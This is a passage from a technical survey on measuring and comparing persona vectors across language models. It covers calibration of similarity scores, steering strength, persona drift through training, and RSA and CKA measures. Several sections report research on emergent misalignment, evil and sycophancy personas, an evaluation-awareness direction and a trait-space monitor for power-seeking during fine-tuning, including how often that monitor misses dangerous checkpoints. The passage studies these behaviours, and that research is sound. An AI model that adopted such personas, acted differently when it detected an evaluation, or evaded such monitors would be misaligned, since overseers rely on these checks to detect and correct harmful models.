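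Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the expected maximum similarity score across layer pairs of unrelated models is at most μ + Cσ√(log M). Here μ and σ are the average and spread of the chance scores, M is the number of layer pairs and C is a constant. Deeper models can therefore look more similar merely because they have more pairs to search. The researchers confirmed this by replacing activations with random numbers and finding that the maximum rose as they added layers.

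Their correction repeats the same search on data with no real correspondence. Applied to persona vectors, it would work like this:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers, for example the correlation between the two models' tables of trait cosines. Record the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the trait labels in one model, using the same shuffle at every layer. "Politeness" in one model might now line up with "humour" in the other.
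3. Recompute the whole grid and record its maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times, and find the value c that only 5% of the maxima exceed, counting T among them.

For measures whose highest possible value is 1, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, write the corrected score as

T_cal = max((T − c)/(1 − c), 0)

With T = 0.60 and c = 0.35, the corrected score is 0.25/0.65, or about 0.38. A T below 0.35 would give 0. Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the correction accounts for the effective number of cells. Gröger and colleagues found in their simulation that correcting each cell separately and then taking the maximum does not solve the problem.

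The correction can change conclusions. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, similarity measured by linear CKA, a global measure, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, although part of this drop came from also correcting for the models' widths. For a measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

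Shuffling needs enough traits, because four traits have only 24 possible orders and the smallest possible p-value is then 1/24, about 0.04. Shuffling also assumes that the labels are interchangeable, which isn't true if the list contains several near-synonyms for kindness and only one word for dishonesty. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data.

Another solution is to pick the best pair of layers using half of the traits, then report the similarity of the held-out half at that pair. The halves should not share near-synonyms, or the selection will still inflate the held-out similarity somewhat. Held-out data removes the selection bias, but a shuffle is still useful for checking whether the remaining similarity exceeds chance.

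How much selection matters depends on how much the candidates really differ. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best probe at each layer on one half of their held-out data and scored it on the other. On the second half, the layer they had fixed in advance scored within 0.006 of the best layer in every case, so searching for a better one would have gained almost nothing. But in Gemma's upper layers, where steering truthfulness hardly works, the steering direction that looked best on the first half moved the model the wrong way on the second.

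### Token positions

The three usual choices of token position capture different information. The last prompt token reflects the model's state just before it generates a response. A mean over the prompt includes the tokens of the instruction, so a vector computed from "be cruel" and "be kind" prompts partly reflects the presence of text about cruelty in the input. A mean over the response reflects the text the model generates.

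Frising and Balcells got their most reliable steering from prompt averages, whereas Anthropic chose response averages. When Sadeghi and Becker read truthfulness from activations, the last token of the text gave higher scores than an average over the answer in all three models, by 0.007 to 0.016. For sentiment, averaging over the whole review was slightly better, but not significantly so after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that sentiment is spread across the text, so averaging loses little. Many persona traits are probably spread out in the same way, which would favour averages, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test any.

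Activations from the last prompt token and averages over the response are both hard to match across models. In a chat model, the last prompt token usually belongs to the template that opens the assistant's turn, and templates differ between model families. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this by using plain text without templates. Response averages depend on the length of the response. If a model is rude for 50 tokens and then gives 150 tokens of ordinary advice, the rudeness contributes only a quarter as much to the average as it would if the reply had ended after the first 50 tokens. Averaging over the same number of opening tokens in both models reduces this problem.

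### Activation scale

The cosine between two vectors does not depend on their lengths, but steering does. Adding 2.5 times a persona vector may overwhelm one model and barely affect another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues met this problem within OLMo-3-7B, whose activations changed greatly in length during training. They therefore expressed the steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length:

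h ← h + c·μ·v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction. The factor μ is the average length of the steered model's activations at that layer, measured at the last prompt token, and c is the chosen fraction of μ. If μ is 40 and c is 0.5, the added vector has length 20, however long the original persona vector was.

Even so, the same c does not have the same effect in every model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to choose c separately for each model and trait to keep the text coherent. For sycophancy, they used 0.5 in the OLMo-3 base model and 0.2 in Apertus-8B.

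Sadeghi and Becker's models suggest why. At the layer they used, activations have a length of about 10 in Llama and about 40,000 in Gemma. The average within-class variance per dimension (the variance among texts with the same label) is about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Multiplying this by the number of dimensions (4,096 in Llama and 3,840 in Gemma) and taking the square root gives the typical distance of an activation from its class mean, roughly 6 in Llama and 4,000 to 5,000 in Gemma.

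A push of a tenth of the activation length has size 1 in Llama, about a sixth of the normal variation. In Gemma it has size 4,000, nearly as large as the normal variation. Most of the length of Gemma's activations must come from a component that nearly all the texts share, so length is a poor guide to how far a push takes the model from its usual states. Sadeghi and Becker found that a push of a tenth had about 100 times the side effect in Gemma that it had in Llama, so they used a hundredth of the length for Gemma.

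### Matching by side effect

A more direct way to equalise the dose is to measure how much steering disturbs text unrelated to the trait. Sadeghi and Becker took 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and compared the model's predictions for the next token with and without steering:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T)

Here p₀ and p_T are the predicted probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. To compare two vectors, or the same trait in two models, the researcher picks a value of K and finds the steering effect of each at that value:

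1. Steer at several strengths, recording K and the effect on the trait at each one.
2. Find the two neighbouring strengths whose K values lie on either side of the target.
3. Interpolate between their effects using √K, because for small pushes K grows with the square of the strength.

For example, suppose the target is K = 0.0016, and the neighbouring strengths give K = 0.0009 with an effect of 0.2 and K = 0.0025 with an effect of 0.4. The square root of the target is 0.04, halfway between the neighbours' square roots of 0.03 and 0.05, so the matched effect is 0.3, halfway between 0.2 and 0.4.

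Sadeghi and Becker set a separate target for each model, concept and layer, so they did not measure steering effects at different depths at exactly the same K. For truthfulness in Llama, the target was 0.0004 at layer 4 and 0.0062 at layer 28. The layer 28 target allowed a much larger side effect, yet truthfulness still barely moved, so the difference in targets cannot explain why steering lost its effect there.

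K covers only the next token of neutral sentences, so equal K does not guarantee equal disruption elsewhere. A persona vector might hardly affect encyclopedia text while changing every reply in a conversation. The targets were also very mild, about 0.001 to 0.003 at the main layer. Persona steering is usually stronger, and the square rule may fail at higher strengths, so the tested strengths need to lie close together around the target. Repeating the comparison at several values of K would show whether the result depends on the value chosen. Sadeghi and Becker did this from a quarter to four times their target, and their main finding, that the best steering direction differs from the best probe, held throughout.

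## Comparing models that descend from the same base model

Models trained from the same base model start with the same coordinates, so researchers can directly compute the cosine similarity between their persona vectors or steer one model with the other's vector. Both methods require that training has not changed the coordinates too much.

There is some reason to expect the coordinates to stay the same during fine-tuning. Rotating the residual stream does not change the loss, so to a first approximation a training step along the gradient does not rotate it. Small rotations can still add up over a long run, and the Adam optimiser does not follow the gradient exactly. Many fine-tunes use LoRA, which should also limit the drift because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

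### The chance level for cosines

The cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. About 95% of these cosines lie between −0.03 and 0.03, so even 0.1 would be very unlikely by chance.

Unlike random directions, persona vectors are computed from activations, which vary far more along some directions than others. Two persona vectors can therefore share components that have nothing to do with the trait. The analysis can also add similarity, as it did in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Nadaf compared how training had shifted the activations of three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each trained on a different kind of bad advice. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90. The chance level for random directions at this width is 0.014, but matched random weight changes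 put through the same analysis reached 0.11. A similarity of 0.08 would therefore have been well above the first baseline but below the second.

A control from Moskvoretskii and colleagues' steering tests could provide a better baseline for persona vectors than random directions. They took the responses used to compute a real vector, randomly swapped the "trait" and "no trait" labels, and recomputed the difference of means. The cosine between two models' shuffled vectors would measure how much similarity arises without any trait.

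### How far post-training turns a direction

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) extracted a direction that separates prompts telling the model it is talking to a real user from prompts mentioning an AI evaluator. They did this for the OLMo-3 base model and three later versions to track the direction through post-training. The first version had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers. The second had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The third, "Think", is a reasoning model.

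The direction changed noticeably between the base model and SFT, but hardly at all in later stages. Steering with it still had a larger effect at each successive stage, so a model's response to a direction can change even when the direction stays the same.

The refusal direction changed much more. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and instruct versions, and had limited effect when transferred to them.

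| Direction | Models compared | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | SFT, DPO and Think versions of OLMo-3 | 0.998 or higher | Heidari and colleagues |
| Evaluation awareness | Base and post-trained OLMo-3 | 0.72 (7B), 0.83 (32B) | Heidari and colleagues |
| Harmful or harmless prompt | Four base models and their successors | 0.82 to 0.96 | Tsatsos |
| Four persona traits | Earliest and final vectors in OLMo-3-7B pretraining | About 0.3 | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
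| Refusal | Base and post-trained models | Very low | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |

A low cosine between related models can come from drifting coordinates or from a change in how the models represent the trait. A control direction, such as the difference between a model's activations on French and English text, can help tell which. If the control's cosine between the models stays near 1 while the cosine for refusal falls, the representation of refusal has changed. If both fall, the coordinates have probably drifted, and the comparison needs an activation map. For refusal, a change in the representation seems more likely, since post-training teaches refusal directly and Tsatsos's direction remained largely intact through post-training.

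### Persona vectors through the training of OLMo-3 and Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed persona vectors through far more of training. They used 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, and tried to extract vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at each checkpoint. They then steered with each vector on 20 neutral prompts, sampled ten responses per prompt, and had a judge score the responses for the trait.

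The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model's text was too incoherent or showed too little of the trait to pass the filter, so the directions may have existed earlier. The evil vector reached its full effect almost at once, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Where vectors worked, their effects were 3 to 10 times as large as those of random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels.

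The researchers next used the base model's vectors to steer its post-trained versions. OLMo-3 is post-trained with SFT, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. Vectors from very early checkpoints steered the final model, although those from later checkpoints generally had larger effects.

DPO weakened steering the most, and RLVR weakened it only slightly further. DPO probably made evil and sycophancy harder to bring out, rather than just changing their directions, because both traits became harder to steer even with vectors extracted from the post-trained models instead of the base model. SFT made impoliteness harder to steer but seemed to make evil easier. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but this cannot explain why vectors extracted from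 the base model had a stronger effect. Another possible cause is that they tested the post-trained models in a chat format.

The results only partly replicated on Apertus-8B. Its earliest public checkpoint comes after 1.4% of pretraining, too late to test the 0.22% figure. Vectors from its base checkpoints mostly steered the instruct version, and post-training suppressed them less than in OLMo-3. But vectors for the evil trait from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the instruct version.

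### Why vectors with a cosine of 0.3 can both work

The earliest OLMo-3 vectors steered the finished assistant even though they had low cosine similarity to the final vectors. In Apertus, the vectors changed direction less during pretraining, but most of the evil vectors failed to transfer. Cosine similarity therefore poorly predicts whether a vector will transfer, at least at moderate values.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a small push u changes the trait score in proportion to g·u, where g is the direction in which the target model's score rises fastest. Each persona vector has a part along g, which changes behaviour, and a remainder n perpendicular to g, which does not. If all vectors have length 1 and the two persona vectors have equal effects, then

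v₁ = a·g + √(1 − a²)·n₁ and v₂ = a·g + √(1 − a²)·n₂

and their cosine is

v₁·v₂ = a² + (1 − a²)(n₁·n₂)

If a = 0.55 and the remainders are perpendicular, the persona vectors have a cosine of 0.30 even though they steer equally well. If a = 0 and the remainders have a cosine of 0.6, the persona vectors also have a cosine of 0.6, but neither steers at all. The second case could explain the vectors in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 but no steering effect. Cosine was still useful in that study, because comparing the vectors for four different cues revealed a shared direction only in Gemma-3 12B, the one model where steering worked.

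In OLMo-3, the remainders may partly reflect different versions of a trait. The evil responses used for extraction contained more sadism as pretraining progressed, and the sycophantic ones became less evasive about problematic views.

Very high cosines are more informative, because the angle between a new vector and g is at most the angle between the new vector and a working vector plus the angle between the working vector and g. With a = 0.55, the working vector is about 57 degrees from g. A new vector whose cosine with the working vector is 0.998 is less than 4 degrees further from g, so it keeps at least 90% of the effect. If the cosine is below about 0.84, the new vector could have no effect, or even the opposite one. That is the worst case, and a random rotation would reduce the effect less, but cosines of 0.72 or 0.83 between a base model and its successors still need a steering test.

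### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why persona vectors might survive post-training. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires modelling the people who write it or appear in it. In this account, post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. If so, a model should use the same internal directions for the Assistant's traits as for other characters' traits, and two assistants built on the same base model should differ mainly in where their default character lies along these directions.

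*The Assistant Axis* reports that the direction separating the Assistant from other roles already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. A later section covers related evidence from sparse autoencoders.

The OLMo-3 results support part of this account by showing that pretraining produces directions for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness that still affect behaviour after post-training. But they do not show that the Assistant is itself one of the characters learned in pretraining. If post-training had built the Assistant from scratch, the model might have kept its older directions for evil characters, and adding one of them could still make the Assistant behave badly.

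Some of the evidence in this section fits Marks and colleagues' account less well. The base model's refusal direction transferred poorly, and so did most of the evil vectors in Apertus. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training creates some new representations, and they are unsure how complete their account is. They also warn of a streetlight effect, because representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, and researchers would then find them disproportionately often.

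### Do harmful fine-tunes share a direction?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may begin to praise dictators. According to the persona selection model, the training examples are evidence that the Assistant is a malicious or careless character, and the model then acts as that character everywhere. Different harmful datasets might therefore push a model in the same direction.

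Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model on different datasets and found that the resulting misalignment directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing one fine-tuned model's direction from another also reduced the second model's misalignment. Because all the fine-tuned models shared a starting model, the result does not show that unrelated models develop similar directions.

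Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data and found that the agreement depended on its format:

| Base model | Training data of the two fine-tunes | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
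| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |

The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

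Noise may explain some of the low cosines. Writing harmful advice as code also made it less effective at causing misalignment, so the directions from code-trained models may come from fewer or weaker examples. But removing a direction that was mostly noise should have little effect, and the removal here more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. Their fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the base model were closer to those of the training data. Across four models trained on insecure code, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75. It averaged −0.08 for models given an evil system prompt without fine-tuning, but varied widely between them. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning,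 so this test does not distinguish the two in every model.

Nadaf found evidence that harmful fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. Before any such fine-tuning, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses with two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and one a cautious speaker. The differences in activations between the two prompts formed a small subspace in each of four domains, including code. On a scale from 0 to 1, these subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

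Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the persona subspace from its activations. This cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing a random subspace left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked bad characters in general. The model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the experiment cannot show that the subspace came from pretraining.

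These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a model can have a "reckless speaker" subspace that covers both code and advice even if fine-tuning on code moves the model in a different direction than fine-tuning on advice does.

### Shared attention heads

Finding similar directions in two models does not show that the same parts of the network produce them. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tune into the starting model and measured how far this moved the starting model's activations towards the fine-tune's misalignment direction.

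Three of the 368 candidate heads ranked among the top five in all three fine-tunes. If the top fives were independent random picks, the expected number of heads common to all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. The picks were not fully independent, though, because the researchers estimated all three directions from the same responses, written by the medical model.

Replacing each fine-tune's top five heads with those of the starting model reduced misaligned answers:

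| Fine-tune | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Swapping their outputs between fine-tunes restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. These tests used only nine prompts. All three datasets also consisted of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues also found high agreement. Repeating the test on a code-trained model would show whether the shared heads are specific to advice.

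### Response length as a confound

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust some findings about emergent misalignment are. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. The harmful data caused broad misalignment. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse it and protect the model against further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, further harmful training could misalign the model again.

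They also tracked the direction of the LoRA weights during training, which earlier work had reported turning suddenly as misalignment emerged. They saw such a turn in the first phase but not in the later ones, so it did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

A direction shared by two fine-tunes that show emergent misalignment could partly reflect a shared style. If the misaligned responses in both fine-tunes are shorter than the aligned ones, their difference vectors may be similar partly because both encode length. Matching the lengths before computing the vectors would remove this source of similarity.

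### Shifts that persona vectors miss

Fine-tuning can change a model's default behaviour without changing its persona vectors at all. If it moves every activation by the same amount t, the shift cancels in the difference of means:

(h⁺ + t) − (h⁻ + t) = h⁺ − h⁻

The cosine between the old and new persona vectors is then 1, even if t has moved the model a long way towards "evil".

An exploratory forum study compared the mean activations of 48 to 200 roles before and after narrow fine-tuning in several model families. One common shift accounted for most of the change. It also appeared in a control that stayed aligned, so the shift alone is not a sign of misalignment. Within each family, the more misaligned models tended to have an assistant role that had moved further than the other roles, but with only three to five fine-tunes per family, this pattern is suggestive at best.

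In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and, before fine-tuning, extracted directions from each for seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly ran 115 neutral prompts and projected each model's mean activation onto these fixed directions to measure how far it had moved along each one.

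Most of the movement followed a single pattern, in which harmlessness and helpfulness fell and power-seeking rose. In Llama and Gemma, even harmless training on maths problems moved the model in this direction, though less far than harmful training did. Distance alone was also not enough to identify harmful training, since two Llama fine-tunes moved equally far along this pattern but gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. A monitor that used all seven traits and was fitted separately to each model missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones on datasets it had not seen.

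These directions stayed useful because LoRA fine-tuning changed the models only modestly. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, harmful training moved the models in much the same direction as with LoRA, with cosines of at least 0.91. But the distance levelled off within ten steps, so it no longer tracked how far misalignment had progressed. They warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for a different training method, a longer run or a starting model that is already misaligned.

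## Comparing how traits are arranged inside each model

Rotating a model's activation space does not change the angles between its traits, so researchers can compare how traits are arranged in two models without mapping one space onto the other. Scherbakov and colleagues took this approach. It can show, for example, that sycophancy lies close to politeness and far from honesty in both models, even if the models use different coordinates.

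### Representational similarity analysis

The most direct method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience:

1. Extract vectors for the same T traits from both models, using the same method and one chosen layer in each model.
2. Within each model, compute the cosine between every two trait vectors. This gives T(T − 1)/2 cosines per model.
3. List the two models' cosines in the same order and correlate the lists.
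4. Shuffle the trait names in one model and repeat step 3, to see how often wrongly labelled traits agree as well as correctly labelled ones.

In an invented example with four traits, each model has six cosines:

| Pair of traits | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, politeness | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sycophancy, humour | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sycophancy, evil | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Politeness, humour | 0.1 | 0.2 |
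| Politeness, evil | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Humour, evil | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Both lists have a mean of 0.1. After we subtract this mean from each entry, the products of matching entries add up to 0.52, and the squares add up to 0.62 for A and 0.48 for B. The correlation is 0.52/√(0.62 × 0.48), or about 0.95.

The usual significance test for a correlation, which would give p ≈ 0.003 here, assumes that the six pairs of cosines are independent. They are not, because each trait vector is used in three cosines. The relabelling test in step 4, also called a Mantel test, accounts for this by renaming whole traits instead of shuffling single cosines. For example, swapping the names of sycophancy and humour in B lowers the correlation to 0.68, and the other 22 wrong labellings lower it further. The correct labelling gives the highest correlation of the 24, so p = 1/24, or about 0.04, which is the lowest value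 possible with four traits. With five traits, there are 120 possible labellings and the minimum p is about 0.008.

The correlation does not depend on the average size of the cosines. Halving all of B's cosines would leave it at 0.95, even though B's traits would then be much less entangled than A's. Some studies replace the cosine in step 2 with a Pearson correlation between the two vectors. The Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average coordinate first, so a rotation can change the result. The difference between the two measures is often small, and Geng and colleagues got similar results with both.

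### Linear CKA and SVCCA

Two other common measures start from two tables of activations, X for one model and Y for the other. Each row is one item, which can be a text or a trait vector, and each column is one coordinate. The tables must have the same n items but can have different numbers of columns. Both measures first subtract each column's mean.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) computes the dot products between all the items within each model, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. It then takes the cosine between these two tables, treating each as one long vector:

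CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of items, including each item with itself. Unlike RSA with cosines, CKA gives more weight to longer vectors. If the items are trait vectors, subtracting the column means also removes the role-play component they share.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each table to the directions that account for most of its variance, often 99%. It then looks for one direction in each model such that the items' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this for further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the k correlations:

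SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ)/k

The measures differ in which changes to a model leave the score the same:

| Measure | Changes that do not affect the score |
|---|---|
| RSA with cosines | Rotation, changing the length of any vector |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, multiplying all vectors by the same number, adding the same vector to every item |
| SVCCA | Any invertible linear change within the directions it keeps, adding the same vector to every item |

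SVCCA is a poor choice for comparing how traits are arranged because it tolerates invertible linear changes. Such a change can turn any set of independent vectors into any other, so it can move sycophancy from beside politeness to beside evil. SVCCA also breaks down with few items. Four trait vectors span only three dimensions after their mean is subtracted, and if SVCCA keeps all three, any two models score 1. It is better suited to thousands of texts, as when Chen and colleagues used it to match layers.

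### Why CKA approaches 1 when traits are few

Ordinary CKA also fails with few items, because of the diagonals of the tables K and L. Suppose the items are random vectors with 4,096 coordinates of variance 1. The dot product of a vector with itself is then about 4,096, while the dot product of two different vectors is typically about 64 in size. Both tables are therefore nearly multiples of the identity matrix, and CKA is close to 1 even though the tables share only their large diagonals.

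Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the score that unrelated random data should produce. If both models have width d, it simplifies to d/(d + n + 1):

| Number of items | Expected CKA for unrelated data at width 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.999 |
| 240 | 0.94 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 |
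| 100,000 | 0.04 |

Real trait vectors vary mostly along a few directions, so the effective d is smaller. With 20 effective dimensions, the formula gives about 0.08 for 240 traits but still 0.8 for four.

The problem also arises with real recordings. Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at the same images. Shuffling the images, which destroys any real correspondence, hardly changed ordinary CKA. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to language-model activations even raised ordinary CKA.

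Debiased CKA fixes this by leaving out the diagonals. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of drug mechanisms, writes out the formula. Let K₀ and L₀ be the tables with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones:

h(K, L) = [tr(K₀L₀) + (**1**ᵀK₀**1**)(**1**ᵀL₀**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀK₀L₀**1**)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = h(K, L)/√(h(K, K) × h(L, L))

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and averages about 0 for unrelated data. In the brain-scan comparison, it fell to zero when Murphy and colleagues shuffled the images.

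Debiased CKA needs at least four items because of the n − 3 in its formula, but four are too few for a useful result. With four items, the correction leaves only two free numbers per model, so the score is the cosine between two vectors in a plane. For unrelated models, it would be above 0.7 or below −0.7 about half the time. In the four-trait example, debiased CKA is exactly 1, but three of the wrong labellings also give 1, so the relabelling test gives p = 4/24, or about 0.17.

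*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) derives the bias in alignment estimates when researchers sample the features as well as the inputs. This matters for brains, where researchers can record only some of the neurons. In a language model they can read every coordinate, so the number of inputs is the main concern.

### Calibration and its side effects

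The shuffling method that Gröger and colleagues used for grids of layers also corrects the bias in a single comparison. For CKA, its results closely matched those of the analytic correction. It also works for measures that have no analytic correction.

The chance level of CKA grows roughly with d/n, where d is the model's width and n is the number of texts, so wider models look more alike on the same texts. Measures based on nearest neighbours avoid most of this effect. If each text has k neighbours, two unrelated models share a fraction k/(n − 1) of them on average, whatever their widths. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 texts, this fraction is about 0.01.

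Gröger and colleagues found that calibration weakened the trend towards higher CKA in more capable models but not the trend for nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. Calibration subtracts the CKA that the best of all layer pairs would reach by chance, and this chance level rises with the effective dimension of the activations. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they fixed the layer at mid-depth or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend with language-model size. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. This is another reason to choose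 the layers in advance when comparing personas.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with comparing neighbour scores across studies that use different numbers of items. With more items and the same k, the k nearest neighbours are closer together, so the test depends on smaller differences and the overlap usually falls. Ten neighbours are a quarter of a list of 40 traits but only about 4% of a list of 240. Studies with trait lists of different lengths should therefore use the same ratio of k to the number of traits.

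### Similarity on ordinary text

Even a well-calibrated score is weak evidence about a single trait if the items are ordinary texts, because most of the variation in activations comes from topic, wording and syntax. *The Assistant Axis* found that, on 18,777 responses to real chat messages, all the directions that distinguish personas together accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in three models' activations.

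A single trait has even less influence on CKA, because each direction counts in proportion to the square of its variance. Suppose ten directions carry 9.9% of the variance each and match perfectly between two models. The remaining 1% lies along the sycophancy direction, which has nothing in common between them. CKA is then

10 × 0.099² / (10 × 0.099² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.999

Two models can look almost identical even though they represent sycophancy in unrelated ways, or look different even though their trait directions are identical. Using trait vectors as the items being compared avoids both errors. For a claim about sycophancy alone, the relevant test compares each model's list of cosines between the sycophancy vector and every other trait vector.

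### The Assistant Axis in three models

*The Assistant Axis* compared how roles are arranged inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to develop 275 roles, such as "gamer", "oracle" and "hive", with five system prompts for each role and 240 questions shared by all roles. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role, and gave another 1,200 responses as its default self. After filtering, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations for each role and subtracted the mean over all roles.

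They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the role vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Covering 70% of the variance took 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama.

To compare components between models, they computed the cosine of each component with every role vector in the same model. These cosines are the role loadings. Two components are similar if roles with high loadings in one model also have high loadings in the other. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with 240 traits instead of roles. The correlations between loadings were:

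| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, first | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Roles, second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| Roles, third | 0.56 | Near 0 |
| Traits, first | Above 0.81 | 0.93 with Qwen, above 0.81 with Llama |
| Traits, second | 0.86 | Above 0.70 |
| Traits, third | 0.91 | Above 0.72 |

The first role component runs from fantastical characters such as "bard" and "ghost" to professional ones such as "reviewer" and "consultant". The default Assistant lies almost at the professional end, but not near either end of the next nine components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as "hive" to individuals such as "teenager", while in Gemma it runs from informal roles such as "bartender" to systematic ones such as "theorist".

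Using separate vectors for full and partial role-play may have contributed to the agreement on the first component, because this contrast could produce a role-play axis in any model. The trait vectors are a useful check because they are differences between opposite prompts. Their first component also separates traits expected of an assistant, such as "calm" and "methodical", from traits such as "flippant" and "bitter".

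The low correlations for later components are also hard to interpret. If two components explain similar amounts of variance, a small disturbance can mix them or swap their order, even when the models arrange the roles in similar ways. RSA on the full table of role similarities would avoid this problem.

The models agree less on where the Assistant lies among the traits. These are the five traits with the highest and lowest cosine similarity to each model's default activation:

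| Model | Nearest traits | Most distant traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | Poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen | Pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | Flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
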